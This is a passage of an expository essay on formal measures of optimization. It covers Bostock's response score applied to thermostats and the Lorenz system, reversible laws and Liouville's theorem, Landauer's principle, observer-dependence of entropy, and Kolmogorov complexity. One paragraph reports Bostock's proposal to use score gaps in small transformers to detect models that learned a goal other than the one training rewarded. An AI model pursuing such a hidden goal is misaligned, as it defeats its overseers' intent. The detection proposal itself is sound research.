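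In continuous time, the total can also be negative. A companion paper by Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019) relates the total to how much faster the system is with feedback than without. A thermostat that corrects continuously at a rate k, with no delay, has |S| = ω/√(ω² + k²). This is below 1 at every frequency, so the thermostat never amplifies a disturbance, and the total is −πk/2. *The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer* (2025) also derives a negative total for a controller that estimates a nearly repeating disturbance and cancels it.

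A device need not have a single response score. The same thermostat can reduce the effect of one disturbance and increase the effect of another, so its score depends on which disturbance we test.

### A thermostat with limited power

In a fourth post, Bostock tested the score on more difficult systems. One was a thermostat that can heat or cool the room by at most 1 degree per unit of time. It runs at full power when the room is more than 1 degree away from 25, and at power proportional to the distance when the room is closer.

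The thermostat scores zero while it runs at full power. A room that starts at 10 degrees reaches 20 after ten units of time, and a room that starts slightly warmer ends warmer by the same amount. The score rises only when the temperature is between 24 and 26 degrees, where the thermostat adjusts its output. A room that starts at 20 degrees reaches 24 after four units of time. During the remaining six, any small change in temperature shrinks by a factor of e per unit of time, so the score after ten units is about 6 nats. A room that starts between 24 and 26 degrees scores about 10 nats.

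This matches Bostock's expectation that the score should be high where the thermostat has control. But it is odd as a measure of steering, because the thermostat scores zero when it is heating a cold room at full power and scores highest when it has almost nothing left to do.

Bostock compensated by adding up 1 − C over all starting temperatures from 5 to 45 degrees, where C is the ratio inside the logarithm. The total was 19.961 at full power and 9.980 with the maximum power halved. Halving the width of the adjustment zone barely changed the full-power total, which became 19.611. Bostock noted that these totals are close to 2 × power × time and took this as a good sign.

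We can derive the formula without a simulation. A change in the room's temperature persists in full in the frozen world, so C is the slope of the final temperature with respect to the starting temperature. Adding up 1 − C over the range of starting temperatures therefore gives the range's original width minus its final width. Rooms that start at 5 and 45 degrees end at 15 and 35, so the range shrinks from 40 degrees to 20. In exact arithmetic, the width of the adjustment zone has no effect, and the small differences presumably come from the simulation.

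The total is a good measure of the thermostat's power, but it is no longer a property of a single history. Unlike the local ratio, it depends on the choice of a range of starting temperatures and a scale for measuring them. The total is in degrees, and a different scale would weight the starts differently.

### A stable system with a negative score

Bostock also tested the Lorenz system, a well-known set of three equations:

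dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz.

According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lorenz equations*, the equations come from a simplified description of convection in a fluid, and one motivation for them was to show that accurate long-range weather forecasts are impossible. Bostock kept σ = 10 and β = 8/3, and varied ρ. The first equation in Bostock's post has the opposite sign, but the reported behaviour fits the standard form above.

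With ρ = 0.8, all three variables approach zero from any starting point. Bostock chose x as the part A, changed the initial value of y, and measured the effects on later values of y and z. The scores were negative, meaning that the change had larger effects than it would have if x were frozen, even though the system converges.

The mathematics, which Bostock found hard to interpret, is quite simple near zero. If we freeze x, a small change in y dies away as e^(−t). If x can respond, it follows y and pushes y further in the same direction, so the change dies away more slowly, roughly as e^(−0.185t). After five units of time, about 37% of the change is left with x responding and 0.7% with x frozen, which gives a score of −4.0 nats.

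A metal bar behaves similarly. Suppose it is divided into two halves, and a tenth of the temperature difference between them flows from the warmer half to the cooler half at each step. If the first half starts a degree warmer, after ten steps it is still 0.55 degrees warmer than it would otherwise have been. If we freeze the temperature of the second half, the first half ends up only 0.35 degrees warmer, because the frozen half absorbs heat without warming up and so never passes any back. The responding half therefore scores −0.46 nats. Both halves converge to a common temperature, but neither steers the other towards it.

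This is an advantage over definitions based on convergence, which could not easily exclude the metal bar. A negative score also does not necessarily mean that a system is getting out of control, because the score only compares a response with the absence of that response.

### Corrections that go too far

In another test of the stable Lorenz system, Bostock changed the initial value of z instead of y. For a short time, the effect on z had one sign when x responded and the opposite sign when x was frozen. The ratio of the two effects was therefore negative and had no real logarithm.

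The same thing can happen with a thermostat that overcorrects. The table shows how much of one extra degree remains after one step for different values of k.

| k | Change left with the thermostat responding (degrees) | Change left with it frozen (degrees) | Score (nats) | Score if we ignore the sign (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Infinite | Infinite |
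| 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | Undefined | 0.69 |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | 1 | Undefined | −0.41 |

The fourth post's formula takes the absolute value of the ratio, which keeps the score real, but Bostock's 2023 summary omits the absolute value. Ignoring the sign seems reasonable for these thermostats because the room still gets closer to its original course at k = 1.5 but not at k = 2.5. However, the score can then go to infinity whenever a change passes through zero from positive to negative, so a thermostat that swings back and forth would appear infinitely strong at the instants when it crosses the target.

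### The chaotic case

numericjungle's *Dynamical Systems Lab 5 Lorenz* (2026) derives the value of ρ above which none of the system's resting points is stable, which is about 24.74 for Bostock's σ and β. Bostock tested ρ = 28, where the system is chaotic. The scores fluctuated wildly but became negative in most cases.

We can explain this trend by looking at what happens when x is frozen. Let Δy and Δz be the differences between the frozen world and the actual one. They change as follows:

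d(Δy)/dt = −xΔz − Δy

d(Δz)/dt = xΔy − βΔz.

If x does not respond, its two terms cancel in the rate of change of Δy² + Δz², leaving only terms that reduce it. The overall difference therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t), even though the actual system is chaotic. When x does respond, a small difference grows on average by about e^(0.9t), so all the growth must come from x's response. The scores for y and z still jump because each difference repeatedly passes through zero.

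Bostock also tried freezing x for only the first ten units of time and then letting it respond again. The scores then got worse only up to a limit. Bostock considered this a good sign, since something that acts for a limited time should have a limited effect.

Bostock also checked whether the score is well defined in a chaotic system by comparing initial changes of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, and also 10⁻⁷ in a longer simulation. The results mostly agreed, as the theory predicts, because the equations are smooth and so the limit exists at any finite time. But changes grow as e^(0.9t), so a change of 10⁻⁷ becomes as large as the system's normal movements after roughly 20 units of time. Estimating the score by simulation at later times therefore requires smaller initial changes.

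The chaotic case also shows that a set of states can converge even when a single change does not. As numericjungle calculates, a small volume of states shrinks at a constant rate of σ + 1 + β, whatever the value of ρ. With Bostock's settings, the volume shrinks by a factor of about 860,000 per unit of time. The states collapse onto a thin sheet, while neighbouring states on the sheet move apart.

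### Control without a goal

Like the entropy measures, the response score doesn't use a state ordering, so a thermostat that reliably brings a room to a deadly temperature scores as well as one that keeps it comfortable.

In the 2023 summary, Bostock suggested that something like a goal can still be inferred from the score, because histories with a high score tend to be good for A and, along a single variable, the score resembles the second derivative of a utility function. The thermostat with limited power supports the first idea, because its score is highest near 25 degrees. The original feedback thermostat doesn't support it, because its score, −n ln(1 − k), is the same at 45 degrees as at 25. A constant second derivative would fit a utility that falls with the square of the distance from a target, but it wouldn't show whether that target was 25 or 30 degrees.

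*Differential Optimization Reframes and Generalizes Utility-Maximization*, a follow-up from December 2023, sorts the earlier variables by their scores and identifies those with no local influence on the later variable. This shows which disturbances a part can neutralize. If an agent can always bring f to its favourite value, p has no influence on f, and the agent's score is infinite. An infinite score doesn't imply that f is at a favourite value, because a part can also hold f at a value that nobody wants.

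The score can be negative for an agent that pursues its goal well. Suppose an investor wants as much money as possible and earns 10% a year. If she starts with an extra dollar and invests it, she has an extra $2.59 after ten years. If we freeze her investments, the extra dollar is never invested and she still has one extra dollar. Her score is −ln 2.59, or −0.95 nats. Her response led to an outcome she prefers, but it also made the effect of the initial change larger, so the score is negative. The score works for goals that require keeping a variable steady, but it can have the wrong sign for goals that have no end point.

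### Large changes and sensors that round

Bostock pointed out that the score is local, so what the system would do at a very different temperature doesn't affect it. This locality makes a prior unnecessary, but it can hide an obvious response.

Suppose the feedback thermostat has a digital thermometer that rounds to the nearest degree. If the room starts at 15 degrees, a small enough change in that temperature alters none of the readings in the first ten steps, so the thermostat repeats its original actions and scores zero, like the playback device. If the room starts a full degree warmer, the readings change, and after ten steps only 0.3 or 0.4 degrees of the difference remain. The rounding thermostat works almost as well as the original, but the infinitesimal test doesn't detect this.

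We could use a change of one degree instead of taking a limit. But we would then have to choose the size of the change, and the units would no longer cancel exactly, because a nonlinear scale can stretch the responding system's effect and the frozen system's effect by different amounts.

The response score relies on small changes, which are impossible in systems with discrete states. It therefore doesn't apply to Bostock's earlier thermostats with three settings, the Game of Life, or a checkers program.

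### Several variables at once

A disturbance often affects many variables, and a part can suppress it in one direction while amplifying it in another. In 2024, Bostock proposed a version for several variables that replaces the two derivatives with the determinants of two matrices. One determinant measures how much the system expands or shrinks a small volume when A responds, and the other measures the same thing when A is frozen.

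Suppose a controller cuts a disturbance's effect on a boat's heading to a quarter but makes the disturbance's effect on the boat's speed four times as large. The volume stays the same, so the controller scores zero, like a controller that does nothing. Scoring the two variables separately gives 1.39 and −1.39, and the formula doesn't specify how to weigh them. The determinants also require equal numbers of earlier and later variables, so Bostock proposed another formula for cases where the numbers differ.

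### Choosing the part to freeze

In Bostock's definition, A can be any set of variables. The third post mentioned that one might want a natural division of the network, in the sense of John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, but didn't require one.

The choice of A can change the result completely. If A is the room's own temperature at step 5, freezing it blocks the only path from the start to step 10, so the frozen effect is zero, the ratio is infinite, and the score is minus infinity. The definition allows this choice, although a room's temperature is a strange candidate for an optimizer.

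Even if we agree on the device, its score can depend on which of its variables we freeze. Suppose a control unit sends instructions to a heater. In one design, each instruction is a number of degrees to add, and freezing the instructions gives the usual score of 1.05 nats after ten steps. In another design, each instruction is the temperature the room should reach next. If nothing disturbs the room, the two designs produce the same temperatures. But in the second design, frozen instructions bring the room to the same temperature whatever its starting temperature, so the control unit scores minus infinity.

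The scores differ because the heater in the second design needs its own thermometer to reach a required temperature, so freezing the control unit leaves another responsive part in place. Freezing the heat output instead would restore the score of 1.05. The score therefore gives a clear answer once someone has divided the system sensibly, but it can't alone establish which division is sensible.

### Adding a distribution back

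*Briefly Extending Differential Optimization to Distributions* (Bostock, March 2024) extends the score to cases in which someone is uncertain about the starting state. Its example has a past variable P, an agent A and a future variable F. The agent observes P, so A = P, and moves the value 80% of the way to zero, so F = P − 0.8A = 0.2P. A change in P changes F by the same amount when A is frozen, but by only a fifth as much when A responds, so the response score is −ln 0.2 = 1.61 nats.

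Now suppose P has a normal distribution with standard deviation s, so F has a standard deviation of 0.2s. To represent an agent that cannot respond, Bostock lets A depend on P′, an independent copy of P with the same distribution. F becomes P − 0.8P′, with variance s² + 0.64s² = 1.64s² and standard deviation 1.28s. The entropy of a normal distribution rises with the logarithm of its standard deviation, so F's entropy is ln(1.28/0.2) = 1.86 nats higher when the agent cannot respond.

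This is more than 1.61 because the calculation counts the variance of P twice, once through P itself and once through the copy that drives the agent. Bostock's earlier method of removing correlations did the same. Holding the copy at a fixed value and averaging over the possible values corrects the double counting. The agent then contributes no variance, the standard deviation without a response is s, and the difference is ln(1/0.2) = 1.61 nats, as before.

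The entropy of a continuous variable is not well defined by itself, but the problematic part cancels when we subtract one entropy from another. Changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't affect the difference between the entropies, but a nonlinear change of scale does, because the two distributions cover different ranges. The extension also doesn't allow an agent to have several sets of arrows going in and out. Bostock's method of copying P works for an agent that observes once and acts once, but not directly for a thermostat that keeps reading the temperature it has just changed.

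In March and April 2024, Bostock tested the distribution version on very small transformer models, a kind of neural network. Each model supplied every other number in a sequence, and a mostly fixed formula supplied the rest. Bostock trained the models to make the formula's next number fall in a chosen set of good values, then compared the entropy of that number when the model responded to the actual sequence with its entropy when the same output was inserted into other sequences.

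Larger models generally optimized more, and in most cases their scores were close to what their success rates predicted. But the two can differ greatly. Bostock imagined a model for which six of the eight possible values are good, and whose sequences continue with the same good value 85% of the time and the same bad value the other 15%. A random choice would succeed 75% of the time, so the success rate accounts for only 0.03 nats. The actual score would be 1.66 nats, because the model has narrowed eight possibilities to two. Bostock suggested using such gaps to detect models that have learned a different goal from the one their training rewarded.

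The measurement also does not count anything a model achieves without responding to its input. If a model has learned to produce the same helpful number whatever the sequence, freezing its output changes nothing, so it scores zero for the same reason as the playback device.

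## Reversible laws and the optimization of a part

Deterministic trajectories can merge, so once the four-state system from the first section reaches D, its state doesn't show where it started. A rule is reversible if no two states have the same successor. *Liouville's Theorem and the Foundation of Classical Mechanics* treats reversibility as a basic assumption of classical mechanics. Under a reversible rule, every state has one past and one future, so trajectories can't merge or split. Reversibility limits optimization in a way that determinism alone does not.

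### Rules that only rearrange states

In a finite system, a reversible rule can only rearrange the states. No two states have the same successor, so each step moves the probabilities in a distribution to new states without combining or splitting them, and the entropy stays the same. Suppose the rule moves A to B, B to C, C to D and D back to A. If the states start with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, those probabilities shift by one state at every step, but the entropy is always 1.75 bits.

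Flint's basins cannot shrink in such a system if we count whole states. Suppose every state in a basin B reaches a target T and stays there. After enough steps, all the states from B are in T and still differ from one another, so T has at least as many states as B.

In fact, T must contain all of B. Applying a reversible law repeatedly to a finite set of states eventually returns each state to itself, so a state that stays in T from some point on must have started in T. By Flint's standard, a finite reversible universe can therefore contain bottle caps but no optimizing systems. This conclusion does not apply to the Game of Life, whose rule is not reversible because many different boards become the same empty board.

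### Liouville's theorem

In a continuous system, trajectories can converge even if they never merge. Ten steps of the feedback thermostat shrink a 40-degree range of starting temperatures to about 14 degrees. Yet rooms that start at different temperatures never reach exactly the same temperature, and we could calculate each room's starting temperature from its final one.

Liouville's theorem rules out this kind of shrinking for the complete states of a closed mechanical system. A complete state lists the position and momentum of every particle, and physicists call the space of all such states phase space. The theorem says that a set of starting states keeps the same volume in phase space as it moves. For one position q and one momentum p, the laws of motion have the form

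dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q,

where H is a function called the Hamiltonian, usually the total energy. A small area expands at the rate

∂(dq/dt)/∂q + ∂(dp/dt)/∂p = ∂²H/∂q∂p − ∂²H/∂p∂q = 0.

A region of possible states that stretches in one direction therefore shrinks equally in another. The textbook section *Liouville's Theorem* proves the general case and compares the possible states to an incompressible fluid. In its pendulum example, an elliptical region of starting states stretches into a thin layer but keeps its area.

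The same textbook section works through an apparent exception, a spring with friction, which comes to rest from any starting point. With the numbers chosen there, the area of a set of positions and velocities shrinks by a factor of e^(−0.6t), so only 0.25% of it is left after ten units of time. But we can write the spring's motion in Hamilton's form if we define its momentum as mass times velocity times e^(0.6t). This factor grows exactly as fast as the area of positions and velocities shrinks, so the area in position and momentum stays constant.

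This is a mathematical device, and it shows that whether volume is conserved depends on the choice of coordinates. A real spring slows down because its energy goes into the molecules of the spring and the surrounding air. Its position and velocity are only a small part of the complete state, and Liouville's theorem doesn't prevent part of the state from converging.

The theorem also keeps the entropy of any distribution over complete states constant over time. Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics*, point out that the continuous version of entropy, which physicists call Gibbs entropy, is constant under every one-to-one rule that preserves volume. It therefore never rises or falls in a closed mechanical system, whatever the prior.

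### Swapping a mess for a blank

A two-bit universe shows what optimization can still achieve under such laws. One bit represents whether a room is tidy (0) or untidy (1), and the other is a memory. The law swaps the two bits.

| Room and memory at the start | Room and memory one step later |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If the memory starts at 0, the room always ends up tidy, and the memory holds the room's old value. The room converges because both of its starting states lead to the same final state, but the whole universe does not, because its two possible starting states lead to different final states.

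We can express this in terms of entropy by assuming the room is equally likely to be tidy or untidy and varying the prior over the memory.

| Probability that the memory starts at 1 | Room's entropy before and after (bits) | Memory's entropy before and after (bits) | Total at both times (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 1 | 1.47 |
| 0.5 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 2 |

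Swapping the room's state with that of a blank memory removes the whole bit of entropy from the room. A memory that is blank 90% of the time removes about half a bit, and a random memory removes nothing. If the room was probably tidy to begin with, swapping with a random memory makes the room less likely to be tidy.

The blank memory is essential. Over all four states of this universe, the room is tidy in two before the step and in two after it. No reversible rule can change this count, because such a rule only rearranges the states. If every state of the whole universe has equal weight, the distribution never changes, so no part becomes more likely to be in a good state. A part can improve reliably only if the starting states don't all have equal weight, as when the memory always starts at 0.

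None of this requires uncertainty about the actual state. Someone who knows that the universe started at (1, 0) assigns it zero entropy throughout, but can still see that the room went from untidy to tidy and would also have ended up tidy if the universe had started at (0, 0).

### Three ways to pay for order

Daniel C, in *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025), divides the universe into an agent, the part it optimizes and the remaining environment. The entropy of the optimized part can fall while the total does not in three ways:

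- the agent releases waste heat into the environment;
- the agent measures the part and stores the result in its own memory;
- the agent uses information that it already has about the part.

The swap is an example of storing the disorder in memory. Another is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that operates a small door between two halves of a box of gas and lets molecules pass only to the right. When it has finished, a molecule on the right may have started on either side. Since the laws are reversible, the complete state must still determine which side the molecule started on, so the demon's memory has to record it. If 100 molecules were each equally likely to start on either side, the demon needs at least 100 blank bits of memory to gather them all on the right.

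A memory that already holds information about the room can be used to tidy it, even if the memory isn't blank. Suppose the memory contains a copy of the room's bit, and the rule flips the room's bit whenever the memory is 1. This reversible rule sends (0, 0) to (0, 0) and (1, 1) to (0, 1), so the room always ends up tidy and the memory stays as random as before. The total entropy stays at 1 bit, because the room's entropy and its mutual information with the memory both fall from 1 bit to 0. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem allows the same exchange of one bit of information for one bit of entropy. Here too the starting condition is special, since a memory unrelated to the room would leave the room random.

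Blank memory eventually runs out. If a room becomes untidy at random before every step, a memory with 100 blank bits can be used to tidy it only 100 times, and after that someone has to clear the memory. Clearing a bit of unknown value means sending both 0 and 1 to 0, which a reversible universe cannot do unless the old value goes somewhere else.

This is the reasoning behind Landauer's principle, which Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961. Erasing one random bit into surroundings at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so erasing a gigabyte of random data releases at least 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ joules. Real computers release far more. The limit does not apply to a bit whose value is also recorded elsewhere, because the flipping rule can use the copy to clear the bit without releasing heat.

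The surroundings can absorb this heat only because they are not yet in equilibrium with everything else. A robot that tidies a room needs a charged battery, just as a builder needs food, and both ultimately rely on the large temperature difference between the sun and the space around it. Explaining each special condition by an earlier one leads back to the beginning of the universe. Goldstein and colleagues argue that the universe must have had very special initial conditions for its history to have a thermodynamic direction. The Past Hypothesis, as philosophers call it, is the assumption that the universe started with very low entropy.

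This direction depends entirely on the universe's starting state, not on its laws. Swapping is its own inverse, so the rule that takes (1, 0) to (0, 1) also takes (0, 1) to (1, 0), which blanks the memory and returns the old mess to the room.

### Why convergence is temporary

In the two-bit universe, a second step puts the mess back. A larger memory only delays this. Suppose a room is one cell in a ring of 101 cells, the other 100 are blank memory, and the rule moves the content of every cell one place around the ring. An untidy room is then tidy from step 1 through step 100, and its original mess returns at step 101.

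Poincaré's recurrence theorem extends this to continuous systems with a limited phase space, such as a gas in a sealed container. Almost every trajectory eventually returns as close as we like to its starting point. The proof in *Liouville's Theorem* takes a small region U of starting states and follows it step by step. Each image of U has the same volume as U, and the available volume is finite, so two of the images must eventually overlap. If the images after i and j steps overlap, with j smaller than i, running both back j steps shows that the image after i − j steps overlaps U itself. If U occupies a thousandth of the available volume, some of its states must return to U within 1,000 steps.

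There are exceptions, such as a pendulum with exactly enough energy to approach the upright position without passing it. But these exceptions have zero total volume, so they cannot make up a basin. The textbook section concludes that a closed mechanical system with a limited phase space has no attractors, and so no target sets in Flint's sense.

In its most striking example, all the air in a sealed room starts within a centimetre of one corner. The air spreads out, but the theorem implies that for almost every such start it will eventually return to the corner, and will keep returning. Boltzmann reportedly answered "You should wait that long!" when someone confronted him with this problem.

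A simpler case illustrates his point. Suppose a box holds 100 molecules whose arrangement changes completely every second, and each assignment of molecules to the left and right halves occurs equally often. All the molecules are then in the left half about once every 2¹⁰⁰ seconds, which is 4 × 10²² years, or about three trillion times the age of the universe.

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint accepts that anything sealed in a chamber eventually runs out of power and decays, so strictly speaking there are no optimizing systems. He doesn't consider this a serious problem, since people say that a thermostat keeps a house warm without adding that caveat. To avoid the problem, he proposes either supplying power from outside or requiring the system to approach its target only up to some time T. Dovetail reaches a similar conclusion about ergodic systems, whose trajectories eventually spread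 out over the whole state space, and suggests that optimization can be a temporary property of a trajectory.

A time limit deals with recurrence but not with the counting problem. The states in a basin remain distinct at every step, so even a temporary target must contain as many whole states as the basin. Flint's definition also needs a detail he mentions only briefly, that the configuration moving toward the target is that of "some part of the universe".

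### Coarse descriptions and reproducible results

We can also describe the whole universe in less detail instead of singling out a part. Coarse-graining groups together whole states that give the same values for a set of large-scale measurements, such as temperature and pressure. Each group is a macrostate, and a single whole state is a microstate. The Boltzmann entropy of a system is the logarithm of the volume of its current macrostate, or of the number of microstates in it if there are finitely many.

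For the box of 100 molecules, we can ignore speeds and measure only how many molecules are on the left. If all 100 are there, only one arrangement fits and the Boltzmann entropy is zero. If 50 are on each side, about 10²⁹ arrangements fit and the entropy is 96.3 bits. A gas that starts on the left and spreads evenly therefore gains 96.3 bits of Boltzmann entropy, even if someone knows exactly where each molecule is.

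A coarse description of a system can converge even though its whole state cannot. *Convergence, and lack of convergence, of phase space distributions to microcanonical equilibrium* (2024) proves that a coarse-grained distribution approaches equilibrium if the system is strongly mixing, meaning that any set of starting states eventually spreads so evenly that each region holds its proportional share. This is consistent with recurrence because individual trajectories return near their starting points at different times, so their returns don't show up in the distribution as a whole.

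However, this convergence is towards the largest macrostate, as in the metal bar, and most people want optimization to mean reaching a small one. Jaynes (1965), in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, argues that this is possible only within limits. Suppose an experimenter can control only a few large-scale quantities, and her preparation leaves 1,024 microstates open. The laws carry these to 1,024 different final microstates. If she wants the same final macrostate every time, it must have room for all of them. A macrostate with 256 microstates could hold at most a quarter, so she would fail at least three times out of four. A reproducible process therefore cannot end in a smaller macrostate than it started in, which Jaynes presents as the real reason for the second law of thermodynamics.

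For example, if the builders in Flint's sealed chamber reliably turn food and materials into a house, the final macrostate, which includes the house, the waste and the heat, has at least as much phase-space volume as the initial one. The target is small compared with the basin only if we count arrangements of bricks and ignore the air molecules.

A coarse description can also leave out the facts that determine what happens next. Jaynes's example is the spin echo, an experiment on the magnetism of atomic nuclei. The nuclei start aligned, then turn at slightly different rates until the sample has no measurable magnetization. After a suitable pulse, they realign and a strong magnetization reappears. Before the pulse, large-scale measurements could not distinguish the sample from one at rest, but the relations between its nuclei were different and still depended on what the experimenter had done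 earlier.

### Whether macrostates need an observer

The choice of macrostates seems to make entropy depend on the observer again. Jaynes says that the volume of a macrostate measures our ignorance of the true microstate when we know only the large-scale quantities. He also emphasizes that one object can have many entropies. We might measure the temperature, pressure and volume of a crystal of Rochelle salt in one set of experiments, and its temperature, strain and electric polarization in another. Asking for the crystal's entropy has no meaning until we choose which set of quantities to use. Grad (1961) similarly writes that the proper choice depends on the observer's interests, the phenomena and the precision available.

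The critic who questioned Altair's comparison with length objected that if macrostates reflect our uncertainty, it seems to follow that ice cubes melt because we become more uncertain of their state, which seems wrong. Goldstein and colleagues make the same objection by asking whether heat flowed from hot to cold before humans existed, and whether it does so in distant stars. If so, nobody's knowledge can explain the flow.

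They also argue that measuring entropy by our ignorance can give the wrong number. Suppose an isolated room contains a battery-powered heater, and we don't know whether it is on. After ten minutes, the room's entropy is 300 bits if the heater was on and 100 if it was off. If we give each possibility a probability of one half, the entropy of our distribution is 201 bits, which is the average plus one bit for not knowing which case we are in, but the room's thermodynamic entropy is either 100 or 300 bits.

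A defender of Jaynes can answer the ice objection by separating why the ice melts from why a person who knows only the temperature can predict that it will. The ice melts because of its starting state and the laws, and it would melt even if someone knew every molecule. Ignorance is relevant only to the second question. The person can predict the melting because almost all the microstates that fit what she knows lead to melted ice. This seems right, but the explanation then depends on how many microstates behave in a certain way, which is not a fact about her.

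Jaynes's other answer is that the volume also measures an experimenter's control, which he calls perhaps the more pertinent reading. Someone who can set only the temperature and pressure produces a different microstate each time, whatever she believes. This removes belief from the definition, but the definition still refers to an experimenter's equipment, and ice also melts on planets where there are no experimenters.

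Goldstein and colleagues prefer to leave observers out. The Boltzmann entropy depends on the actual microstate and on how we group the states, not on what anyone knows. They admit that the grouping is partly a human choice, but see the result as an objective answer to a question that interests humans. Jaynes had dismissed proofs of the second law based on coarse-graining because the increase in entropy reflects how someone chose to divide up the states.

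Goldstein and colleagues reply that the choice of macrostates matters less as systems get larger. In the box of 100 molecules, treating everything from 45 to 55 molecules on the left as one macrostate raises the entropy of an even split from 96.3 to 99.5 bits, or by about 3%. With 10,000 molecules, grouping everything from 4,500 to 5,500 raises it by only 0.07%. This argument works for gases, but not for an optimizer in a small system such as the two-bit universe.

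Daniel C defends a connection between knowledge and entropy by pointing out that knowledge is physical. If someone learns what is in the demon's full memory, her brain has mutual information with it, which she could use to clear the memory without releasing heat. This physical record gives the demon more capacity to sort molecules. On this view, a change of belief matters only if it comes with such a record. Someone else who is certain of the memory's contents for no good reason also assigns it zero entropy, but her attempt to clear it would fail as often as a guess. Daniel C measures this information by the length of descriptions to avoid relying on anyone's probability distribution.

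Choosing a part involves an observer in a weaker sense than ignorance does. Someone who knows the complete history of the two-bit universe can still choose to look at the room and see that it improved. But nothing in the rule favours the room over the memory. Someone who wanted blank memories would think the step from (1, 0) to (0, 1) made things worse, because improving the room filled the memory.

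## Measuring a single state by the length of its description

When a critic objected that nobody's uncertainty can make ice melt, Altair answered with Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a state x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes a fixed general-purpose computer output x and stop. A row of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A row of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because there are so few short programs that fewer than one row in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the row.

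Altair said that an ice cube has lower complexity than the same amount of liquid water, and that this is a fact about the world, not about our beliefs. He also suggested that a system is objectively optimized if the complexity of its state falls.

This idea is attractive because K is defined for a single state, without a distribution over states. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes an example from the physicist Charles Bennett. One computer memory holds the first trillion digits of pi, and another holds a trillion random digits. If someone knows both contents exactly, both have zero entropy. But a very short program can print the first and not the second, and Bennett argued that only the first can be used to do work.

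This is because a reversible computer can clear the first memory without releasing heat. It calculates the digits of pi, uses them to cancel the stored digits, and then runs the calculation backwards to remove the data it produced. The short program replaces the second copy that Landauer's principle requires.

### The entropy of one microstate

Physicists have used description length to define entropy for individual states. Zurek (1989), in *Algorithmic randomness and physical entropy*, measures the disorder of a definite microstate by the length of the shortest message that specifies it to an assumed resolution. A resolution is needed because most real numbers have no finite description. Making it twice as fine adds about one bit for each position and momentum coordinate, for both ice and water.

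Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, build on a version by Péter Gács, in which x is a cell of the state space and not an exact state:

S(x) = K(x) + log₂(volume of x).

If the cells are ordinary macrostates, naming one takes a few thousand bits at most, and S is almost equal to the Boltzmann entropy. If the cells are tiny and equal in volume, we can set the second term to zero, and S equals K.

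The two kinds of cell usually give similar answers. For most of the microstates in a simple macrostate, K is close to the macrostate's Boltzmann entropy. Freezing 18 grams of water lowers its entropy by about 22 joules per kelvin, so a typical ice cube of that size has a complexity about 2.3 × 10²⁴ bits lower than the water it came from.

But some microstates are exceptions. Suppose a box holds a million numbered molecules, with the odd numbers on the left and the even numbers on the right. If we ignore everything except which side each molecule is on, an even split has a Boltzmann entropy of about 999,990 bits, while this arrangement has a very short description. Altair's comparison is therefore true of typical ice and water, but not of every arrangement of the molecules.

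### How far a deterministic rule can change complexity

Suppose a rule f runs for t steps from the state x. A program can calculate the final state from descriptions of x, f and t, so

K(fᵗ(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + K(t) + c,

where c is a constant that depends only on the computer. Describing t takes at most log₂ t bits, plus about 2 log₂ log₂ t bits to mark where the description ends. For 10¹⁸ steps, these terms are 60 and 12 bits. A simple rule can therefore run for 10¹⁸ steps and raise the complexity of the whole state by only about 72 bits, plus the small cost of describing the rule.

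Determinism alone doesn't limit falls in the same way. A rule that sends every state to one blank state can lower the complexity from a million bits to almost nothing in a single step. If the rule is reversible, however, a program can also recover x by running f backwards from the final state, so

K(x) ≤ K(fᵗ(x)) + K(f) + K(t) + c.

The complexity can then fall by no more than it can rise. Lowering it by 1,000 bits would take at least about 2⁹⁸⁰ steps. Ebtekar and Hutter calculate that naming any whole number of Planck times (the natural unit of time in physics) up to the age of the universe takes at most about 219 bits.

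A counter with 60 binary digits illustrates both limits. The rule adds 1 at each step and returns to zero after the highest number. If the counter starts at zero, it shows t after t steps, so for a typical t its complexity rises to about 60 bits. If it starts at a typical number x, it reaches zero after 2⁶⁰ − x steps, and its complexity falls by about 60 bits. But the fall happens only after that number of steps, and specifying that number also specifies x.

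Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf (2015), in *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law*, turn this into a general principle. They postulate that the starting state and the law, including the number of steps, share no information, meaning that describing them together is no shorter than describing them separately. If so, the complexity of the state cannot fall by more than a constant under a reversible law. They connect this result to the second law of thermodynamics.

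Ebtekar and Hutter accept the theorem but not this interpretation. With any law simple enough to write down, the complexity can't rise by a physically meaningful amount either. They conclude that a substantial rise requires randomness, which in classical physics comes from describing states coarsely.

A chaotic rule can supply new complexity even when the laws involve no chance. Suppose the state is an endless row of binary digits, the rule deletes the first digit at each step, and we look only at the first thousand digits. If those digits start as zeros and the later ones are irregular, the visible part has a complexity of about 1,000 bits after 1,000 steps, although naming the number 1,000 takes only a few bits. The new complexity was already in the starting state, in digits our description left out. Ebtekar and Hutter describe reversible rules that behave similarly.

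In their version of the second law, the entropy S of a closed system rarely falls by much, where "rarely" means with low probability under a uniform distribution over the exact states within each cell. The law therefore needs a distribution over states, even though the entropy of a single cell can be defined without one.

### Falls in a part of the universe

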